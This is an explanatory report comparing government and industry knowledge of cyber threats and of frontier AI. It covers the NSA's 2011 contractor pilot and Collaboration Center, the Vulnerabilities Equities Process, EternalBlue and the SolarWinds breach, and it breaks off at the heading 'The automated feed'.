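# Who knows more, government or industry? Cyber threats and frontier AI compared

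## What governments and companies each know about cyber threats and frontier AI

Cyber threat intelligence is knowledge about who attackers are, what they target, and what tools and methods they use. The US government has long gathered it by means that private firms are not allowed to use, and has passed some of it to the companies under attack. By contrast, the companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, run the first tests on their models and decide who else can examine them. Governments learn what an unreleased model can do largely because its developer agrees to show them.

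The claim is that the state knew more than companies about cyber attackers, but now knows less than developers about frontier AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". It argues that the government has the duty to protect national security, while the people who understand the models work outside it. By contrast, government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet came out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws the same contrast and describes frontier AI development as "relatively opaque" to the government.

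The word "reversal" describes this change loosely, because governments still have their knowledge of attackers, while companies know more about a newer subject, frontier AI. Egan and colleagues themselves hold that the government still has unique information on cybersecurity, nuclear security and biosecurity. The government's lead on attackers was also never complete, since companies watch their own networks and services. CSET gives the example of Microsoft, which works with OpenAI to monitor attack activity. It is therefore true only to a degree that governments know more about attackers and that companies know more about frontier AI.

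### Why the state knew attackers better

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US military's codebreaking and interception agency, and it also defends the government's most sensitive networks. Its main source is signals intelligence, gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. NSA says its tasks also include enabling "computer network operations". *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, an NSA recruiting page, mentions warnings of cyber threats alongside "combined defense and offense operations".

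A company under attack sees what reaches its own machines, such as a malicious email, an odd login, or a file left behind. An agency that intercepts the attackers' traffic, or has broken into the server they work from, may see their tools before they use them, the names of their other targets, and sometimes who gives the orders.

US law widens the gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, prohibits entering a computer without authorisation, even for a firm that has traced a thief to a foreign server. *Delegating Hacking Back*, a law review note by Stener, points out that such a firm has to rely on law enforcement, and that Congress has twice declined to let victims "hack back". The objections concerned the risk of blaming the wrong party, the effect on foreign policy, and immunity for the companies. The act excludes the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement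 and intelligence agencies, according to a manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section.

This monopoly has begun to loosen, though the government still decides who gets to look. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a new federal memorandum that lets companies do what the statute otherwise forbids, after rigorous vetting and with federal sign-off. Cooley considers it unclear whether people harmed by such an operation could still sue.

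Secrecy rules keep much of this knowledge inside the agency that gathered it. CSET acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal classified sources or methods. Attackers who learn that the NSA is reading their server will move to another one, so part of the agency's advantage lasts only while it stays silent. The NSA's budget and staff numbers are also classified, according to TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work*, so it is hard to estimate what this advantage costs, and outsiders cannot compare the numbers with company figures.

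The NSA's programmes for companies focus on defence contractors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security, is the coordinating body for the wider economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, CISA oversees partnerships with business across 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. These partnerships include centres where companies and officials exchange information on risks.

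### Why developers know frontier AI better

Five developers stand out for the computing power they use. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the frontier laboratories of two companies that were already very large before the AI boom. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's group. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported that Musk has said it will change its name again.

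Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and planned $720–740 billion for the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of the annual total and Microsoft for about $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for the two companies. Not all of this spending is for AI, and much of the AI share goes on serving customers. Public funding is much smaller. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

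Far less goes to the office that examines frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI evaluates the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, in some cases before release under agreements with developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes this change in terminology. Assessments published before the 2026 renaming still carry the name CAISI.

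Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The four companies spend that much in about six minutes at their third-quarter rate, but testing a model costs far less than building data centres, so the cost of CAISI's own assignments is a better yardstick. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that cost at no less than $84 million a year and CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to authorise $20 million a year, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew the right figure.

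Britain shows that a government can buy more of this capacity if it wants to. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, some of them from the intelligence agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which would leave CAISI with about thirty people. By November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Britain's AI industry is far smaller than America's, so the US office is small partly by choice, not simply because the companies are wealthy.

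Turnover has made it worse. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page, updated at the end of September 2026, lists all six teams as not hiring.

Computing power, or compute, has shifted toward the private sector, as money has. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, found that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. In May 2025, the largest known public machine for AI, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Egan and colleagues put the private share in the United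 States at almost 94%. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

However, owning chips explains less than these figures suggest. In 2019 most of the capacity that Epoch AI counted was still outside the private sector, yet companies already dominated AI development by then, according to Egan and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, and a cloud company does not learn how Claude behaves just by owning the data centre where it runs. How a developer uses the hardware matters more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, to the equivalent of some 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common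 AI chip. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users.

The developer's experiments give it records that no outsider has of what it tried, what failed, and how each version of a model behaved. The developer also controls the model. A government could hire excellent engineers and buy many chips and still have no right to examine a model that a company has not released.

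### Three things called "expertise"

Both halves of the claim tend to rely on the word "expertise", which is used for three separate things: information about adversaries, such as what the NSA collects; the technical skill to build, test and interpret a system; and access, meaning permission and the practical means to examine the system in question. A party can have any of these without the others.

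Someone can have information about adversaries without understanding frontier AI. An NSA analyst, for example, might read the messages of a foreign intelligence service that plans to steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The analyst may know the people planning the theft by name without ever having used the model or having any idea how to train one. CSET treats such theft by China as a present danger.

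CAISI, for example, has technical expertise but no assured access to companies' models. It has teams for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of AI agents. According to NIST's careers page, leading companies work with it "on a voluntary basis", so a developer can decline to give it access to a model.

An organization can also have access to a model without the skill to evaluate it. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI has assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. A secondary school with the necessary hardware could have had the same files, but would have had little idea how to measure the help the model could give a hacker.

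"Knowing more" means different things in cyber defence and frontier AI. The state's lead in cyber defence was mainly in information about adversaries, whereas AI developers lead in technical expertise about their own models and in access to them. These gaps need different remedies. A briefing can supply missing information, but building expertise takes salaries and time, and gaining access requires the developer's consent or a law.

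### Attackers and products

Cyber threats also differ from frontier AI in that the attacker is a third party, while an AI model is the company's own product. A company that suffers a cyber attack may be embarrassed and slow to report it, but it has every reason to want the attacker identified. A frontier AI company knows the most about its model but also has a stake in what anyone finds, because evidence of a dangerous ability may delay a launch, require costly safeguards or show competitors what is possible. CSET expects companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons, and to hesitate to report harm to protect their reputation.

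Egan and colleagues give a mild example. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do and on how outside groups, including governments, had helped to assess the risks. The following year, it published a brief summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model's launch, and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the launch. Google decided when to release this information, though nothing here shows that it hid a danger.

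CAISI and its British counterpart run their own tests, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the company or by vendors of its choosing. But both depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and because only the developer has the model, there is no second source to check against. A cyberattacker, by contrast, usually has several victims, whose accounts an investigator can compare.

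Developers do not always favour secrecy, and governments have interests of their own. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It also reported that CAISI no longer publishes its research, so what the government learns may not reach the public. According to the same report, CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could be softened in deference to the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funds.

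### Four questions for each case

The general claim mixes different subjects, kinds of knowledge and interests, so it needs to be tested on particular events. Asking the same four questions about each event makes the events comparable.

- Who knew first, the government or a company?
- What kind of knowledge was it: information about adversaries, technical expertise, or access?
- How did it pass to the other side, whether by a classified briefing, an automated feed, a testing agreement or a public announcement?
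- Who could compel it, if the party that held the knowledge had preferred to keep it?

A company cannot make the NSA declassify a report, but the government can make a developer give it access to a model if the law at the time allows it.

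## How the NSA passes intelligence to companies: the 2011 contractor pilot and the Collaboration Center

In May 2011 the Pentagon started the Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cyber Pilot, a trial in which the NSA supplied secret data on hackers to private companies, which used it to block attacks. The "defense industrial base" is the Pentagon's name for the firms that equip the armed forces. According to Miles, in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, said that intruders had taken terabytes of data from these firms' corporate networks over a decade. Some of it described minor tank parts, but much concerned sensitive systems such as avionics and satellite communications.

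The pilot is a useful first case because somebody counted how often the NSA's data caught an attack that the companies' own data would have missed.

### From intelligence to a blocked e-mail

The NSA began with what it already knew about attackers' tools. Lynn spoke of signatures "gathered from various intelligence efforts", in a speech quoted in e-mails that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later released. Signatures are built from indicators, which are traces that reveal an attack. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2012), written for the pilot's successor, sorts indicators into five kinds: numeric internet addresses, domain names, e-mail headers, files, and strings, which are pieces of text or code specific to one attacker's activity.

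The indicator for a file may be its size, its behaviour or its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a filter computes the same hash from an e-mail attachment, the attachment is the same file. Hash matching is fast and makes few mistakes, but it only detects exact copies. Changing one byte of the program gives it a new hash, so the filter misses it until someone supplies a new indicator.

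The Pentagon gave the classified indicators to the internet carriers and, in some cases, to the contractors. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink filtered traffic for 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, CSC and SAIC, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011). Two months later, Lynn said there were about 20 participants. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported 17, but its list of defence companies includes the three carriers, so the figures may not be comparable.

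The carriers then had to turn the indicators into signatures, code that a machine can match against passing traffic. They used the signatures to scan incoming e-mail and quarantine infected messages, and for "DNS sinkholing". Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up a website's numeric address. If malware on a contractor's computer tried to look up a domain that the attackers controlled, the carrier blocked or diverted the request so that the malware could not contact them.

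Under this arrangement, the contractor could learn that the carrier had stopped an e-mail without seeing the signature it matched, and the NSA did not have to look at the contractor's traffic. DHS says that in the successor programme, the carrier alerted the company under their commercial contract and any security rules that applied. With the company's permission, the carrier could also tell the government that an alert had occurred and give a few details, but no personal information. When the programme ended, carriers and contractors had to return the government's data or dispose of it.

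Lynn stressed that the government was "not monitoring, intercepting, or storing" private communications, according to Dark Reading's *DOD Expanding Contractor Cybersecurity Program*. EPIC, a privacy group that sued DHS for records of the programme, described it as a way to monitor all traffic that certain carriers delivered to the contractors. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the carriers inspected the traffic using the government's list.

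Even parts of the government knew little about the pilot. In the e-mails the DHS handed over, its director of privacy technology wrote in March 2011 that his office had only just heard of the project. On 11 May he reported that it had started, although the Pentagon had not finished its privacy assessment. He had heard a rumour that the pilot had started and had to ask a colleague at the Pentagon whether it was true.

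### Two detections out of 52

Lynn first reported results on 16 August 2011, about halfway through a trial planned to last 90 days. According to Miles, Lynn said the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and had "shown us hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen". He called intelligence the "special sauce" and was already considering bringing in more companies.

The Defense Department had also commissioned an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, which was less favorable. The Pentagon did not publish the study but gave it to Congress in early 2012. According to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, the NSA's signatures were at first "stale when deployed", and in many cases they stopped only what the companies could have stopped themselves. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic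 Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012), Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, concluded from the study that the NSA had provided few signatures the companies did not already know. He added that the companies had caught advanced attacks with their own methods, which did not depend on signatures and which the NSA probably did not know about.

The pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, according to ExecutiveGov, which cites the Washington Post. Two of them (about 3.8%) were detected using NSA data that the companies lacked. In the other 50, the companies already had the information they needed.

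The 52 cases are hard to reconcile with Lynn's hundreds of stopped intrusions. The two figures may count different things, since a single campaign may send the same infected message to hundreds of employees, but this is a guess. The percentage rests on so few detections that two more would have doubled it. It also doesn't measure severity. If one of the two attacks would have exposed the design of a new aircraft, stopping it may have justified the programme's cost.

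Still, the result falls far short of what "special sauce" suggests, partly because of which companies took part. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are obvious targets for foreign spies and can afford strong security teams, so the NSA's data went first to firms that needed it least. The Carnegie Mellon study found that the measures could particularly benefit companies with weaker defences. It also found that carriers could be trusted with the data, and that the scheme worked without the government directly monitoring private networks.

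Another part of the explanation is that a signature loses value once the attacker changes tools. Secrecy delays sharing because officials must decide who may see the signature and by what channel. A security firm that finds the same malicious file on a customer's network can send out a block immediately.

General Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told Levin that the study had looked at an early stage, and that government and industry each saw signatures the other missed. His best evidence was an incident in which the government watched, on networks abroad, as an adversary tried to take about 3 gigabytes of data from a defence contractor. Officials then had to find someone at the company to tell, which Alexander compared to sending a letter by post about an attack moving at network speed.

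A count of signatures leaves out knowledge of thefts in progress. Knowing about one such theft may be worth more than a long list of old file hashes, but the warning has to reach the victim quickly. In 2012 the general who ran the NSA admitted that there was no fast way to do this.

In January 2012 DHS took over dealings with the carriers and renamed the project the Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). The Pentagon remained the contractors' point of contact. In 2013 President Obama ordered DHS to open the service to all sectors of critical infrastructure.

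### What a company can do with a secret

A carrier can use secret intelligence to filter a company's traffic without anyone at the company seeing it. But when the company's staff need to understand a threat, the government has to brief them.

That normally requires a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check and which makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level (confidential, secret or top secret). The holder must also need the particular information for their work. Defence contractors already employ many cleared people. Banks, power companies and software firms have fewer, and in 2013 Obama ordered DHS to speed up clearances for staff at companies that run critical infrastructure.

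According to the released e-mails, the Pentagon invited the pilot's contractors to a three-hour meeting on 9 December 2011 at a research institute in Alexandria, Virginia, to discuss how they monitored their networks and obtained users' consent. The meeting was held at the secret level, and companies had to forward proof of attendees' clearances two days ahead. The Pentagon limited each company to three people and encouraged companies to bring their lawyers.

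In urgent cases, the government can clear executives for a single occasion. In April 2013, after months of attacks that knocked American banks' websites offline, the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and security officers. They joined a classified video conference from more than 40 FBI field offices to learn who was behind the attacks. The banks had been the first to know about the flood of traffic, since it was hitting their own sites, but they did not know who the attackers were.

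The US government issued two versions of its warnings around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a public one and a more specific classified one. In January, six weeks before the invasion, CISA, the FBI and the NSA published advice on Russian state hackers, listing methods and software flaws that the hackers had used before. On 21 March, Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cyber official, told reporters that the government had seen Russian "preparatory activity" and had shared the details in a classified setting with companies it thought might be affected. She also said that an attack was not certain and urged everyone to patch their systems and tighten their logins.

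An executive who attends such a briefing cannot tell an uncleared colleague about it without committing a crime, even if the colleague is the engineer who runs the company's firewall. The executive also may not type a secret address into that firewall, because an ordinary corporate network is not approved to hold classified data. Software suppliers could see the address there, and so could an intruder already in the network. Under the DHS programme, classified indicators stayed on secure media and moved only within authorised boundaries.

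The executive can still change the company's priorities by bringing forward a repair, putting more people on the night shift, or ordering a search for a technique that public reports already describe. They can also ask the agency for a version of the intelligence that uncleared staff may read. Alexander told senators in March 2013 that the government needed a way to give industry classified information "that they would have to protect", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Clearing more people at companies would allow that, but the engineers would still have trouble using what they were told. The alternative is to remove the secret part before sharing, and the NSA later set up an office based on that approach.

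### The Collaboration Center

The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. Neuberger came up with the idea while running the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate. The center is in a Maryland office park, outside the fence of NSA headquarters at Fort Meade. CyberScoop's *No guns, no guards, no gates* reported in November 2022 that about 75% of the building's 36,000 square feet was unclassified space, where visitors could attend meetings relatively easily.

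Most of the work happens online. In 2022 the center ran more than 200 chat channels where NSA analysts and company researchers could message each other directly, and it counted over 10,000 "analytic exchanges" that year. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who led threat research at the security firm SentinelOne, told CyberScoop that in a typical exchange the NSA sends a few indicators and asks whether the company is seeing anything, and the company sends something back. Guerrero-Saade said researchers used to avoid the government because it took everything they had and returned nothing.

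According to NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships*, the agency and the companies sign non-disclosure agreements to protect each side's privacy. The page lists cloud providers, internet carriers, makers of security software and firms that respond to break-ins as the kinds of partner the NSA wants. The choice reflects scale, since a company whose security software runs on millions of machines can protect all of them with one update, while a contractor that receives an indicator protects only itself. The NSA says the center and its partners have hardened "billions" of devices, a figure that presumably rests on a few partners' large customer bases.

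The NSA says it also shares intelligence faster now. Morgan Adamski, the center's first chief, told a conference in March 2024 that removing the secret parts from intelligence so it could be shared with partners once took weeks or months. MeriTalk reported her saying that the center could now do it within hours, even for intelligence on Chinese operations against critical infrastructure. This directly addresses the "stale when deployed" problem. The intelligence is still useful without the secret parts because a defender can block an attacker's address without knowing how the NSA found it. However, an attacker who sees many defenders block the address at once may infer something about how it was found.

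The center grew from 10 partners to more than 100 in its first year, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Celebrates First Anniversary of Cyber Collaboration Center*. CyberScoop reported more than 250 in November 2022, and the NSA's review of that year, summarised by ExecutiveGov, counted over 300 collaborations. By March 2024 Adamski spoke of more than 1,000 partners and 800 collaboration platforms. These figures count relationships and conversations, not how many attacks the partners stopped or in how many cases the NSA knew something that the partner did not, so they can't be compared with the 3.8% figure from 2011.

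Padraic O'Reilly of CyberSaint, a firm that works with defence companies, told CyberScoop that most small contractors rely on basic measures such as collecting logs and cannot make use of sophisticated intelligence. This is compatible with the Carnegie Mellon finding that weaker firms stood to gain most, because the benefit depends on what they receive. A small machine-parts supplier has nobody to read a report on Chinese hacking methods, but it benefits from a filter that someone else runs.

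The center also offers free security services to any company that has a Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's non-public information, according to the NSA. One stops users from connecting to malicious domains, much as the carriers' sinkholing did in 2011. Others scan a company's internet-facing systems for weak points and run automated test attacks on its internal network. More than 150 small and medium-sized companies used the services in 2022, and Adamski said enrolments rose 400% in 2023.

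The center still operates in 2026, and the NSA still invites companies to apply for partnerships. In an October press release, the NSA (2026) also mentions a Super Intelligence Security Center. The agency founded an Artificial Intelligence Security Center inside the Collaboration Center in 2023 and later took on a role in testing AI models. The Pentagon's older sharing programme for contractors also continues, under its Cyber Crime Center (DC3). The programme began admitting new members again in May 2026 after a brief pause, according to Host (2026) in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*. In its announcement, DC3 promises contractors "a direct line to the U.S. government" for exchanging threat information. CISA ran a separate automated threat feed for the wider economy.

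### What the NSA learns in return

In an NSA article on the center's first year, Adamski said of the agency, "We only see part of the picture."

The gap is widest inside the United States, where the NSA does not watch private networks. Alexander, the head of the NSA, told the Senate committee in 2012 that the government usually heard of an attack after the fact and could not stop attacks it could not see. When John McCain asked about proposals to let the NSA detect attacks on private networks, Alexander opposed them. He expected companies to know of a domestic attack first, and wanted them to monitor those networks using government signatures as well as their own and report what they found immediately.

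Adamski said that firms such as CrowdStrike, which sells security software and investigates break-ins, also had expertise on specific adversaries, which the NSA combined with what it knew from classified sources. Guerrero-Saade, speaking from the company side, likewise said that the agency has unique visibility into networks, while security firms understand what happens on individual machines.

Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate after Neuberger, said that information from defence companies, combined with signals intelligence, had led to big efforts to disrupt attackers, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors*. He did not give enough detail for an outsider to judge how much the companies' information contributed.

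Partners also tell the NSA when its intelligence isn't useful to them. Adamski counted it as a success when a company replied that a report was not what it needed and asked instead for the technical details of a piece of malware so it could write its own signature. The agency can know who wrote the malware without knowing what a defender's product needs to block it.

Companies take part voluntarily and can leave a chat channel at any time. The Pentagon has more leverage over its suppliers, whose contracts require them to report certain breaches within 72 hours.

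### Flaws the government reveals and flaws it keeps

The government's interests and the companies' diverge most over vulnerabilities. The NSA looks for flaws in software partly so that it can break into foreign computers, but American companies run the same software. If the agency tells the maker about a flaw, the maker can fix it for everyone, but the agency loses a way in. Keeping the flaw secret preserves the agency's access and leaves the companies exposed to any other hacker who finds it.

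Since 2010 the US government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency that finds an undisclosed flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and those with a stake have five working days to agree or object. If the agencies cannot agree, the case goes to a review board with members from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, State, Treasury and others. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

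Under the charter, the board weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, and how likely others are to discover it against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether another method would serve as well. The board also considers how relations with companies and allies would change if the government's knowledge came out. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, an agency should tell the maker within seven working days if possible. When it decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year. Some flaws never reach the board, for example when a foreign partner or a supplier gave the government the information on condition of secrecy.

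The best-known disclosure was a flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates, which prove that a website or program comes from its claimed source. Many certificates use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a public key Q is the product of a secret number d and an agreed starting point G on a curve, written Q = d × G. Nobody can feasibly work out d from Q and G. Windows checked that a certificate carried the public key Q of a trusted authority, but not that the certificate used the agreed G. An attacker could therefore pick any secret number d′, calculate a different starting point G′ for which Q = d′ × G′, and sign certificates as if they were the authority.

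The flaw would have been very useful to a spy agency because it could make malware look like genuine signed software or help to read encrypted traffic. The NSA reported it to Microsoft instead. Microsoft released a fix on 14 January 2020 and credited the agency, which had never before accepted public credit for finding such a flaw. CyberScoop reports that staff of the future Collaboration Center helped to discover it before the center opened. In its first year, the center also reported five critical flaws in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software, according to AFCEA.

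The NSA has not always shared what it knew. Its EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in the protocol Windows uses to share files, letting an attacker take over a machine across a network without anyone clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft learned of the flaw only after the NSA had reason to think that someone had stolen the tool, and it released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

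Those who defend keeping some flaws secret can point out that a patch had been available for two months but the victims had not installed it, and that five years of access to foreign computers may have produced very valuable intelligence. Critics, including Microsoft, answer that the company could have patched the flaw years earlier, and that far more machines would then have had the patch by the time of the attack. The charter's question about whether others will discover a flaw also doesn't cover this case, because the Shadow Brokers had the NSA's finished tool and did not need to discover the flaw themselves.

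A software maker takes no part in the decision and cannot demand to know what the government has found in its product. Congress has required a yearly report on the process since 2019. A public version of the report for 2023 said the government had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had withheld at an earlier review, but did not say how many it was still withholding.

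## When companies saw the intrusion first: SolarWinds and the automated threat feed

The SolarWinds breach of 2020 bore out General Alexander's expectation that companies would be the first to know of an attack inside the United States. FireEye, a security company, uncovered a spying operation that had reached nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies, according to CyberScoop. The hackers were widely believed to work for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Michigan Public, 2021). No US agency had noticed them, nor had thousands of other organisations with the same malicious code on their networks.

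### A back door in an update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the attackers left Orion's source code alone and tampered with the "build" process. That process turns the source code programmers write into the program customers run, so a SolarWinds programmer who reread the source code would have found nothing wrong with it.

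In October 2019 the attackers added harmless code to test whether it would reach the finished product. The back door, which SolarWinds calls Sunburst, went out in updates between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, many presumably because security experts advise installing updates promptly.

Sunburst stayed inactive for 11 days after installation, so that a defender who noticed odd traffic would not connect it with the update. It searched the machine for nearly 50 products, including FireEye's security software, and shut them down. It then contacted the attackers, who picked a small number of victims to pursue. On those victims' networks, they stole passwords and digital keys, logged in as if they were employees, and took e-mails and documents.

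FireEye was one of those victims. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. According to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021), this often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but the company checked and found that the employee had not registered the second phone. About 100 people joined the investigation. They learned that the intruders had taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences, and on 8 December the company announced the theft before it knew how the intruders had got in.

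The earliest trace of them was on a server running SolarWinds software. FireEye's analysts took the update apart, working through 3,500 executable files and more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. They found the back door, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published indicators the next day. FireEye also worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a "kill switch" in Sunburst, which stopped it running but did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

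Mandia told the senators that he had contacted intelligence agencies and law enforcement as soon as FireEye knew of its breach, and that the firm had warned its government customers before the public announcement. FireEye also asked Microsoft and the intelligence agencies about the internet addresses the attackers had used, but none of them had seen the addresses before.

FireEye's contracts required it to notify some customers, but it worked out which ones only later. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, pointed out that no rule had required the firm to make its public announcement, and asked whether the country would "still be in the dark" if it had kept quiet.

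### Why the government missed it

General Paul Nakasone, who then ran the NSA and Cyber Command, blamed a legal blind spot. The attackers rented servers in American data centres, including some from Amazon, and the NSA is not allowed to monitor networks inside the United States. Breaking Defense's *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen In US* (2021) quotes him: "We can't see all the dots." The FBI can monitor a domestic server with a warrant, but Nakasone said attackers could finish and leave before one was issued.

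Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said it looked as though the attackers had deliberately used American servers to avoid surveillance, though nobody could know for certain. Several senators gave General Nakasone a chance to argue for wider surveillance powers, but he declined, according to Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021).

The blind spot does not explain why nine federal agencies failed to notice intruders on their own networks. Newsday quoted Senator Ron Wyden as saying the government had "full legal authority to monitor every bit of activity" on those networks. At the hearing, Wyden said the Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so Sunburst could not contact its controllers. SolarWinds confirmed that Orion did not need a connection for its regular work. The NSA already advised organisations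 to block all traffic they did not need.

Mandia was sceptical of this remedy, because FireEye stages more than 600 mock break-ins a year and a firewall has never stopped one. His warning is fair for firewalls in general, but the attackers could not use Sunburst until it contacted them, and the IRS's arrangement blocked that contact. That arrangement would not have stopped every intrusion in the campaign. About 30% of the victims had no link to SolarWinds, according to a Wall Street Journal report that senators cited. Mandia said the attackers also got in by trying passwords leaked from other companies.

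Federal agencies also found it hard to learn about each other's breaches. Microsoft could see which of its government customers the attackers had reached, but its contracts barred it from telling one agency about an attack on another. It had to ask each agency to pass the news on. For a while, Microsoft may have known better than any single agency which parts of the government were affected.

### What security and cloud companies can see

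A security firm doesn't need a warrant to watch a customer's machines, because the customer hires it to do so. CrowdStrike told the senators that its software let it see trillions of security events across thousands of customers. FireEye investigated more than 1,000 breaches in 2020 and keeps a record of the technical traces from 17 years of these investigations. According to Mandia, FireEye also employs over 200 intelligence analysts in more than 20 countries, who try to identify the attackers. The companies sell this information as threat intelligence.

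Cloud providers see a different part of an attack. Microsoft identified 60 customers whose accounts the intruders had entered, 82% of them outside government and some as far away as Israel and the United Arab Emirates. A US agency would have needed permission from many companies and several foreign governments to assemble the same list. But Microsoft could see the attack only once it reached Microsoft's cloud services, because the initial break-in took place on customers' own servers.

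The attackers also made it harder for companies to combine what they knew by using separate internet addresses for each victim, so blocking the addresses found at one company would not have protected another. For most of 2020 the private sector did no better than the government. The attackers read some of Microsoft's source code, and FireEye discovered Sunburst only after becoming a victim. Mandia wrote that most victims did not know anyone had broken in until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

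The government also does not automatically learn what a company knows. Amazon had rented servers to the attackers and might have been able to say a good deal about how the attackers used them. It briefed the committee but declined to send a witness to the public hearing, which annoyed senators from both parties.

### The automated feed

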